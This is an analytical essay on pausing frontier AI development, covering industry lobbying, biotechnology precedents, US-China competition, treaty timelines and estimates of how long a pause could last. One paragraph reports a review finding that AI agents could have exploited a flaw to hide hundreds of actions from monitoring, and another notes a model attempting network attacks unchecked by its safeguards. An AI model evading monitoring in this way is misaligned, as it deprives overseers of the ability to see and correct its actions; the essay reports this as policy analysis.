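Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from work on AI in 2025. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI that year, a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or self-driving cars even once, so the number working against a law on frontier models must have been much smaller. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

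Meta spent more on federal lobbying than the companies that train the best-known models. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million between April and June 2026, while Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbied on.

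Campaign money is larger. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the November 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

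Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

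The networks' spending achieved even less after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, which campaign finance experts attributed to public anger about AI. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The money could still affect legislation, because a state legislator considering a strict bill now knows that sponsoring it might attract an $8 million campaign.

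Public Citizen argues that lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. That may be right, but the number of lobbyists can't prove it, because companies also hire more lobbyists when a law looks likely. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a rise in lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 to the prospect of greater regulation.

In New York, a more informative case, lobbying weakened the RAISE Act far more than it delayed it. Weakening a law can still lengthen the deliberation lag, because it leaves the main question open and the lag lasts until another law settles it.

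### Did biotechnology lack such interests?

In the British debate over embryo research, scientists and families affected by genetic disease led the campaign, and few companies stood to gain or lose much from the vote. Much of the record used to estimate N therefore comes from disputes in which industry played a small part.

Companies were involved in genetic engineering almost from the start. Universities did much of the lobbying against the recombinant DNA bills of 1977, but one of their best arguments came from work that Genentech had paid for. That November, senators heard that scientists had made a human hormone in bacteria. Companies without federal money did not legally have to follow the NIH guidelines. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory to meet the containment rules. Genentech made human insulin first, using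 synthetic DNA, for which the rules were less strict.

The seed companies were even more powerful, and at first one of them wanted regulation. In late 1986 executives from Monsanto, which was developing genetically modified crops, visited Vice President George Bush to ask for federal rules, hoping that official approval would reassure the public. But the industry opposed mandatory labels. In 2012, seed and food companies spent about $46 million against a California ballot measure that would have required labels on modified food, roughly five times what its supporters spent. The measure lost by 51% to 49%. Vermont passed its own labelling law in 2014, and two years later Congress replaced it with a weaker national one, which lets manufacturers use a scannable code instead of words. Leading the Future wants a similar result for AI.

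Industry can shorten the delay before a law passes as well as lengthen it. American companies helped to hold off mandatory labels for two decades, whereas companies in Germany wanted a genetic engineering law quickly after the Hoechst ruling threatened their work. AI companies also want some laws, and those that dislike having different rules in each state have good reason to help Congress pass a national law soon, provided it is weak enough.

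AI companies differ from the seed companies mainly in scale and timing. Monsanto lost sales when regulators were slow to approve its seeds, but AI companies can mostly sell without waiting for approval, so slow regulation often benefits them.

### Where an inquiry would get its evidence

Much of the embryology that Anne McLaren taught Warnock's committee was already in scientific journals. An AI commission could also read many papers, but the companies hold the best evidence on their newest models, including how those models behave during training and what goes wrong. A company could share only the results that suit it.

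A government could give the commission legal power to demand documents and testimony. The Warnock committee had no such power and hardly needed it. Even with that power, a British inquiry would struggle to enforce a demand against a company that keeps its records in California.

*Embedded evaluators* are a partial answer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that each frontier company let outside specialists, such as METR's, work alongside its staff with nearly the same access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has promised to do this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others. The evaluators could also tell whether a paused training run had stopped, which would have been useful in September.

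In a trial of outside access at OpenAI earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reviewed the company's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. AI agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

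Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators would stay independent. Amodei models them on banking supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the industry's funders paid them as well as Anthropic pays its engineers, they would depend on the companies they were checking. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading books before Enron collapsed.

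The objection is strong, but a law could address much of it. Regulators could choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on the industry, bar them from joining a company they had recently inspected, and let them report directly to Parliament or Congress. Confidentiality would still be a problem, as it was when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report. A public inquiry would also have to accept some secrecy, or hear part of its evidence in private.

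### Who should set the pace

After the evaluators, the next step in Amodei's plan is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress. Governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt training. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had, but that extra time to study today's models would be useful. He adds that society must have a say in how AI is used and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate.

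Karpf accepts that Amodei's worry is sincere but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial interests. In his view, every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic, which could revise any that got in its way. He would rather the government enforced the law more aggressively and held companies liable for the harm their products cause. Blue and Hogan make a similar criticism of Asilomar, where the people doing the experiments also decided what the debate was about.

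Karpf is more convincing about who should end a slowdown than about who may begin one. OpenAI did not need anyone else's approval to stop in September, and it would have been odd to wait for Congress. But when training resumes, the public takes on a risk it had no part in judging. The charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is also too sweeping, since he has asked that governments be able to block unsafe models. Karpf's better point is that a company that helps write the rules will tend to propose rules it already follows.

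In its policy plans, OpenAI promises to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards "with or without government support". On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman went further and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Sanders and Sobel want legislators to settle much the same question.

Even if the companies all wanted a pause, they couldn't easily arrange one among themselves, because competitors who promise one another to hold back products may break competition law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that the labs have raised antitrust in Washington. The scientists who signed Berg's letter didn't have this problem, since they weren't selling anything. An exemption for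 safety agreements would make a joint pause easier, but it could also let the leading companies limit competition for their own benefit unless a public body approved each agreement.

President Trump has shown little interest in controlling how fast AI is developed. After the September incidents, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", so for now the decision is left to the companies.

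### Slower laws, easier halts

The concentration of frontier AI in a few companies probably lengthens the time needed to deliberate on and pass any law restricting what they may build. Commissioners would need perhaps a few months to negotiate access to evidence, and once there was a bill, lobbying could add anything from nothing to several years. Biotechnology's record is not a reliable guide to the lobbying delay, because its longest industry fight was over food labels, a much smaller matter than whether a company may train its next model.

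Concentration mainly helps a government carry out a halt once it has decided on one, at least in a country that hosts the main developers. Officials would have few companies to instruct and few large sites to inspect, and OpenAI has shown that a developer can stop within days. Getting a halt ordered is harder, because a compulsory pause needs legal authority and the companies can lobby against it.

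## International competition and the limit it sets on a pause

If the US government ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop training, the order would not apply in China, where several companies build models only months behind theirs. In September 2026, after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump cited competition with China as his reason for keeping up the current one. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Hendrix also lists five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A slowdown would probably have public support in the United States, so competition with China is the harder objection to answer.

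### Rivalry over genes and embryos

Countries competed over biotechnology too. In 1981 the German company Hoechst agreed to spend about $70 million on a department of molecular biology at a Boston hospital, and many Germans took this as a sign that their country was falling behind. In 2012 Hoechst's rival BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina because too few Europeans would accept genetically modified crops.

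Embryo research moved between countries in the same way. Roger Pedersen, a leading American stem cell scientist, announced in 2001 that he was leaving California for Cambridge in England, where the law was clearer. That August President George W. Bush limited federal funding to stem cells that laboratories had already made, and Singapore began recruiting foreign researchers. California's voters responded in 2004 by approving $3 billion of state money for the field. Germany's law of 2002 let scientists import only cells made before that year. After they complained that they could not compete with such old material, the Bundestag moved the cut-off date to May 2007 but kept the ban on making the cells.

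Rivalry was more dangerous where weapons were involved. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes. Western governments were suspicious but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. The seven-month halt on recombinant DNA experiments probably gave Soviet researchers little advantage, because they were still recovering from decades of official hostility to genetics, but a halt of several years might have given them a larger one.

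The birth of gene-edited children in China in 2018 shows that one country's rules can fail without starting an international race. The Chinese health ministry had forbidden pregnancies with gene-edited embryos since 2003, but the rules themselves carried no criminal penalty. Chinese officials condemned the experiment once the news came out, China later made the practice a crime, and no other government hurried to produce edited babies.

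A country that restricted embryo research or GM crops risked losing scientists, patents and jobs. Britain and Germany have had opposite laws on embryo research since 1990, and neither has reason to see the other's law as a security threat. Governments treat frontier AI as both an industry and a weapon, so for them the closest case in biotechnology is the Soviet biological weapons program.

### A pause as long as the lead

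On this view, a country that pauses alone should stop for no longer than its lead lasts. Scott Alexander gave an example in 2023 on Astral Codex Ten. If the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years away, the right length for a pause is "1.9999 years". That gives the West the most time for safety research and political preparation while still letting it finish first.

The arithmetic changes if the rival slows down or if the leader slows without stopping. Suppose both sides normally advance at the same speed and the lead is *L* months. During the pause the rival moves at a fraction *r* of that speed and the leader at a fraction *s*. The gap then shrinks by *r* − *s* months every month, so the lead lasts *L* / (*r* − *s*) months. For a lead of seven months:

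| Rival's speed | If the leader stops | If the leader continues at a quarter of normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 months | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months | 28 months |
| A quarter | 28 months | No limit |

The limit therefore depends on what the rival does at least as much as on the size of the lead. It matters only if the leader would lose something important by being overtaken.

### How far ahead is the United States?

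According to DW, China was once as much as five years behind in top-tier AI and is now a few months behind. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can vary widely. In spring 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind. The tests that DeepSeek chose to report implied a gap of only two months, although the company acknowledged three to six in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because the centre fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026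 AI Index put the best American model just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, but there is no reliable way to convert that percentage into months.

The American lead also varies by skill. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest public models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

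So a pause over hacking might be able to last longer than a pause over office work. But a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

By late November the estimates were moving the other way. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing American export controls and a crackdown on *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

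All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test. The leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and neither government can be sure what the other country's laboratories have. A claimed lead that nobody has checked can be false, as happened in stem cell research. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk used fabricated results to claim that his team had taken stem cells from cloned human embryos, and American supporters of the research cited him as proof that their country was losing its lead.

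Alexander noted that a government might not know how large its lead was or when dangerous AI was close, and that advocates of a carefully timed pause therefore advise being very cautious about both. The smallest gap on Epoch AI's index is four months. A cautious government that planned around that gap and kept one month in reserve could pause for three months, which is about as long as it takes to find someone to chair an inquiry and agree on its questions.

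### Would China keep up its speed?

Part of China's progress comes from American work. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), by tilmanr and Schaeffer, separates what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they get from the United States. The American share includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and, above all, distillation. They argue that planners should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers would then have fewer new models to learn from, and would learn less from each one if American companies also made distillation harder.

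This argument is persuasive up to a point, but nobody knows how much of China's progress a pause would stop. If it stopped half, the seven-month lead would last 14 months. A pause could also speed China up. According to Alexander's summary, Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses, expected the researchers least concerned about safety to move to countries without a pause. She expected governments there to invest more while they had a chance to get ahead, and pressure to end the pause to build as other countries caught up. If she is right, politicians would abandon a pause well before the lead ran out.

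In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the US lead over China should be measured in computing power, not months. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, the country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, and can put more AI workers into the economy or the armed forces. There is a similar imbalance between individual companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

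On this account, the United States could let China catch up and still pull ahead afterwards. Parrack considers ways this could go wrong. For example, China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls might fail. The argument should reassure someone who worries about losing economic or military power, but it does much less to reassure someone who wants to stop *anyone* from building a system that its developers cannot control, because Chinese developers might build one while the Americans waited with their computers idle.

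### Does being first decide everything?

The fear of being overtaken is strongest among people who think the first country to build very advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage. Anthropic, which would benefit from policies that favour American developers, argues that democracies must lead because the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms for AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum belief that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence wins.

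Nuclear history supports the critics. Vermeer notes that some American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly on the atomic bomb indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The United States was not able to dictate terms to the Soviet Union during those four years. AI might be different because it already speeds up AI research, whereas an atomic bomb does not help anyone design a better one. A lead of seven months could therefore grow. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the American lead may already be growing for this reason.

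If advanced AI is hard to control, the first country to build it would be the first to face the danger as well as the first to benefit. How much a government values being first therefore depends on how far it trusts its own developers to control it.

### Two races and a stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, describe two races, one inside the other. In the inner race, American laboratories compete with one another, and in the outer race, the United States competes with China. The two are connected because American companies and officials use "if we slow down, China wins" as their main argument against binding rules, and they would lose that argument if the outer race ended.

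Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a *stag hunt* than to the usual comparison, a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. In AI, the stag is enough time to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

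In the table below, the first number in each cell is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by slowing down if China slows down (4 rather than 3) and by racing if China races (2 rather than 0). It is stable for both to slow down or for both to race, and each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If the United States puts the chance that China will slow down at *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better only when *p* is above two thirds.

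Monitoring can help even if it makes neither side more trustworthy. Suppose inspectors would catch a Chinese breach early enough for the United States to resume before it had lost much, so that the worst outcome for the United States is worth 1 instead of 0. Slowing down is then the better choice when *p* is above one half.

The disputed number is the 3 for racing alone. Anyone who agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins would put it above 4, perhaps at 5, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it trusted the other to pause. Landemore and Tang reply that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous AI is and how long a lead would last, and Washington and the AI companies' critics already disagree about both. Chinese leaders would also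 have to value a shared slowdown more than a lead.

A slowdown is harder to coordinate when more developers are involved. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, all five would do so only 59% of the time. A government can remove much of that uncertainty within its own borders by making the slowdown compulsory, but no authority can impose one on both the United States and China.

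### A global citizens' assembly

Landemore and Tang's answer is assurance, which they say needs verification and a witness that every side finds credible. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification, but they could hardly reassure Beijing, because the companies would hire them and set the limits on their work. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

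Landemore had set out a route to such an assembly a few weeks earlier. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

- AI models would consult hundreds of millions of people through existing chatbots and produce a draft statement within months.
- Participants from around the world would debate the draft with one another online.
- Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their conclusions to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the draft.

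The result would not bind governments. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. She would have preferred to start with the full in-person process but doubts there is enough time. She accepts that a draft written by AI from an unrepresentative sample would have limited legitimacy.

The Global Assembly of late 2021 is a small precedent. Its 100 members, chosen by lot to reflect the world's population, met online to discuss climate change and presented a declaration at the United Nations summit in Glasgow. It showed that organisers can run such a meeting in several languages within months. Governments did not have to act on its advice, and few people have heard of it.

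An assembly could tell governments how much risk people are willing to accept, which no evaluator can. It would be less useful for checking compliance, because its members would have to rely on inspectors to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model. The Chinese government would also have to let its citizens take part freely in a body it did not control. For a pause that has to start soon, inspections that both governments accept matter more than an assembly, which could help decide what should happen afterwards.

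### What Trump and Xi have agreed

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, but not about stopping its development. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control.

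The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out that no written statement from the talks included this. President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so even if Bessent's account is right, two years of further diplomacy would have extended that agreement only modestly.

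An incident channel is worth having because a government that hears quickly about an accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack. But the channel does not let either side check what the other is training. During the UN meetings that September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". But Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*).

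### How long states take to agree

Governments can take as long to reach an agreement with each other as to pass a national law. Sam Altman has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee AI, so the table includes the time it took to create the IAEA. Figures are in years, rounded to about the nearest quarter-year.

| Agreement | Counted from | Time to agree | Further wait to take effect |
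|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute (1956) | President Eisenhower's proposal, 1953 | 2¾ | ¾ |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | First talks, 1958 | 4¾ | 2 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Irish proposal, 1958 | 9¾ | 1¾ |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | British proposal, 1968 | 3¾ | 3 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Framework treaty, 1985 | 2½ | 1¼ |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Start of talks, 1994 | 2¾ | Not in force after 30 years |
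| Cartagena Protocol on trade in GM organisms (2000) | Decision to negotiate, 1995 | 4¼ | 3½ |

The quickest of these took two and a half years to agree, more than twice the largest gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. As with national laws, the list leaves out most failures. France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but governments could not agree whether it should also cover research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after more than six years.

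After a treaty is signed, important countries may take years to join or never do so. France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. The United States, the largest grower of GM crops, has never joined the Cartagena Protocol, and in 1999 it and other big exporters blocked an earlier draft. The Montreal Protocol went better partly because a handful of companies made most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits. Frontier AI also has few producers, and some of them now ask for limits, but their product has no ready substitute.

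Rivals can stop before they have a treaty. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all halted nuclear tests while they negotiated a ban. Each side could detect the other's larger explosions from a distance. France, which had not joined the halt, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections were needed to detect them. AI training runs would be harder to detect than most of those explosions, so a joint halt on AI would probably need inspectors from the start.

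### When the lead is shorter than the inquiry

Competition limits how long a country can pause alone, but it does not change how long people need to learn the subject and deliberate. With a seven-month lead over China, the United States could pause long enough to appoint a commission and hear some of its evidence, but not to pass a broad law. Passing one would take at least two and three quarter years, based on a rough minimum for each stage. The lead would last that long only if China advanced at about a fifth of its normal speed.

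A joint halt would remove that limit for as long as both sides kept to it. The nuclear powers jointly stopped testing for 34 months, about a month longer than that minimum, and still had no treaty when testing resumed.

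## What pause lengths the record can justify

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable models, they would have to decide how long the halt should last or what should end it. The time countries took to pass biotechnology laws seems to suggest a length, and forecasters have a standard method for estimating one from past cases.

### Forecasting from past cases

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls working with a team in Israel on a school course about decision-making. When he asked the members how long a draft would take, their answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's expert on school courses how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years; Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

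*Reference class forecasting* is a formal version of Kahneman's second question. The forecaster lists how the cases in a reference class turned out and places the new case on that list, moving it up or down only for a good reason. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed the method for railways, roads and bridges because their planners are usually too optimistic. He had dozens of railways to compare, whereas the table of biotechnology laws has ten cases, one of which is unfinished.

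The method predicts when a legislature will pass a law, which is still not the same as how long the public needs to think.

### An estimate from ten laws

In order of length, the nine finished cases took three weeks, half a year, 2¼, 3¾, about 4½, 6½, 12¼, 14½ and 16 years. The tenth, the American debate over a federal ban on human cloning, has lasted 29 years without a statute. The median of all ten is 5½ years, halfway between the fifth and sixth cases.

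With so few cases, the true median for laws of this kind could be far from 5½. Statisticians have a simple rule for how far. If the cases are independent, each is as likely to fall above the true median as below it, like a coin toss. The true median lies outside the gap between the second-shortest and second-longest cases only if at least nine of the ten fell on the same side. Ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways, and 22 of those have nine or ten results the same. So the chance that the true median lies inside the gap is

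1 − 22/1,024 ≈ 98%

For these ten cases, the gap ranges from six months to 16 years. Using the third-shortest and third-longest instead narrows the range to between 2¼ and 14½ years, but lowers the probability to 89%.

Including unresolved cases raises the median. Nobody knows how long the American cloning debate will last, but it is already the longest of the ten cases, so we can calculate the median, though not the average. Leaving it out would lower the median to 4½ years. The table probably omits other deadlocks. Adding two more, each unresolved for longer than Britain's 12¼ years, would raise the median to over nine years.

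Removing idle time lowers the median only slightly, to a little over 4½ years, because several of the laws had little or no idle time. The long cases change much more. Germany's genetic engineering law drops from 16 years to 5¾, and the top of the 98% range drops from 16 to 11½. That last figure may be too low, since British MPs changed their minds about embryo research partly during the idle years.

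The biggest problem is that the ten cases are not independent. Five are British, and all of those go back to Warnock's report. Germany's law on stem cell imports grew out of its embryo law. If the British laws count as one case and the two German laws on embryos as another, only five cases remain, and their median is 14½ years whichever law represents each group. There is a 94% probability that the true median lies between the shortest and the longest of the five, but the longest is the American debate, so there is no upper limit. Regrouping the same ten cases moves the estimate from 5½ to 14½ years, which makes it too fragile to write into a law.

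### Four things a pause could wait for

The ranges get narrower, and more useful, once a government has said what it wants to finish before development resumes.

| What has to finish | Time taken | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| An expert safety review | 7 to 19 months | Five: recombinant DNA, H5N1, gain-of-function research and two on fetal research |
| One public inquiry | 14 months to 4 years | Six: three German, one each from Britain, Canada and New Zealand |
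| An inquiry and a narrow law | 2¼ to 3⅓ years | Three: German stem cell imports, British surrogacy agencies, New Zealand's GM rules |
| A broad settlement | 4¾ to 11½ years of work, or 6½ to 16 including idle time | Four: the first broad laws in Britain, Germany (two) and Canada |

The first two ranges are the most reliable. The median expert review took ten months, and the median inquiry took 22 months. All five expert reviews took place during a halt, so they are direct evidence of how long people need for a review when work has stopped. But all five concerned biology, and most were American.

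New Zealand is the only case in the table of a halt that lasted through an inquiry and then a change in the law. Anyone who proposes a three-year AI pause for that purpose is relying on one country's experience with crops. The European Union's halt on GM approvals lasted five and a half years without an inquiry, so three years could easily be too short. California's expert group and SB 53 took only a year, but SB 53 was a disclosure law.

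The fourth range is no precedent for a halt, because most of the work continued while people argued.

### What people now propose

The shortest proposals come from Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its *alignment* (how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend and value). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the start moved from November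 to January and that Amodei will postpone it again if safety progress falls short.

Amodei would like a law to impose a longer wait on every frontier company. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. It would limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build their more capable successors.

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months, mainly so that laboratories and outside experts could write shared safety rules. The Asilomar scientists produced such rules in seven months, so six months was optimistic but not absurd. It would have been far too short for any of the six public inquiries.

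In his September essay, Amodei argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He also mentioned public deliberation as a benefit. Two years would have been enough for all five expert reviews and four of the six inquiries. Whether it is enough for alignment is a scientific question that we cannot answer from the history of embryo law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks alignment will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

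Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. In its *AI 2040*, a recommendation in the form of a story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while development continues. One of the writers, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* that it would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, said the delay would give society time to prepare and to solve the problems. Ten years is within the range for a broad settlement, so the public could probably decide a good deal in that time, though Canada needed longer.

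The pause in MIRI's draft treaty could last longest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek's R1 model from early 2025. The ban would hold until developers could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

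The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement gives no pause length. It requires both scientific consensus and public buy-in, so it calls for time for safety research and deliberation.

| Proposal | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait | 14 days for each new frontier model | Safety |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least 6 weeks | Safety research and security |
| Amodei's legal wait | 60 to 90 days for each new frontier model, extendable | Safety |
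| 2023 open letter | At least 6 months | Safety rules, with some policymaking |
| Amodei's September essay | 1 to 2 years | Safety research, with some deliberation |
| *AI 2040* | About 10 years | Both |
| MIRI's treaty | Potentially decades | Safety research |
| 2025 statement | Until its conditions are met | Both |

Nobody in this table proposes a pause mainly for deliberation or derives a pause's length from how long past laws took. Anyone who uses the biotechnology record to defend one of these lengths is giving a different reason from the proposer's.

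### How little the waits delay

The delay to AI progress can differ from the time a new model is kept out of research. Lifland estimates that a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Applying Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout this period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect.

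Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at superintelligence instead and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

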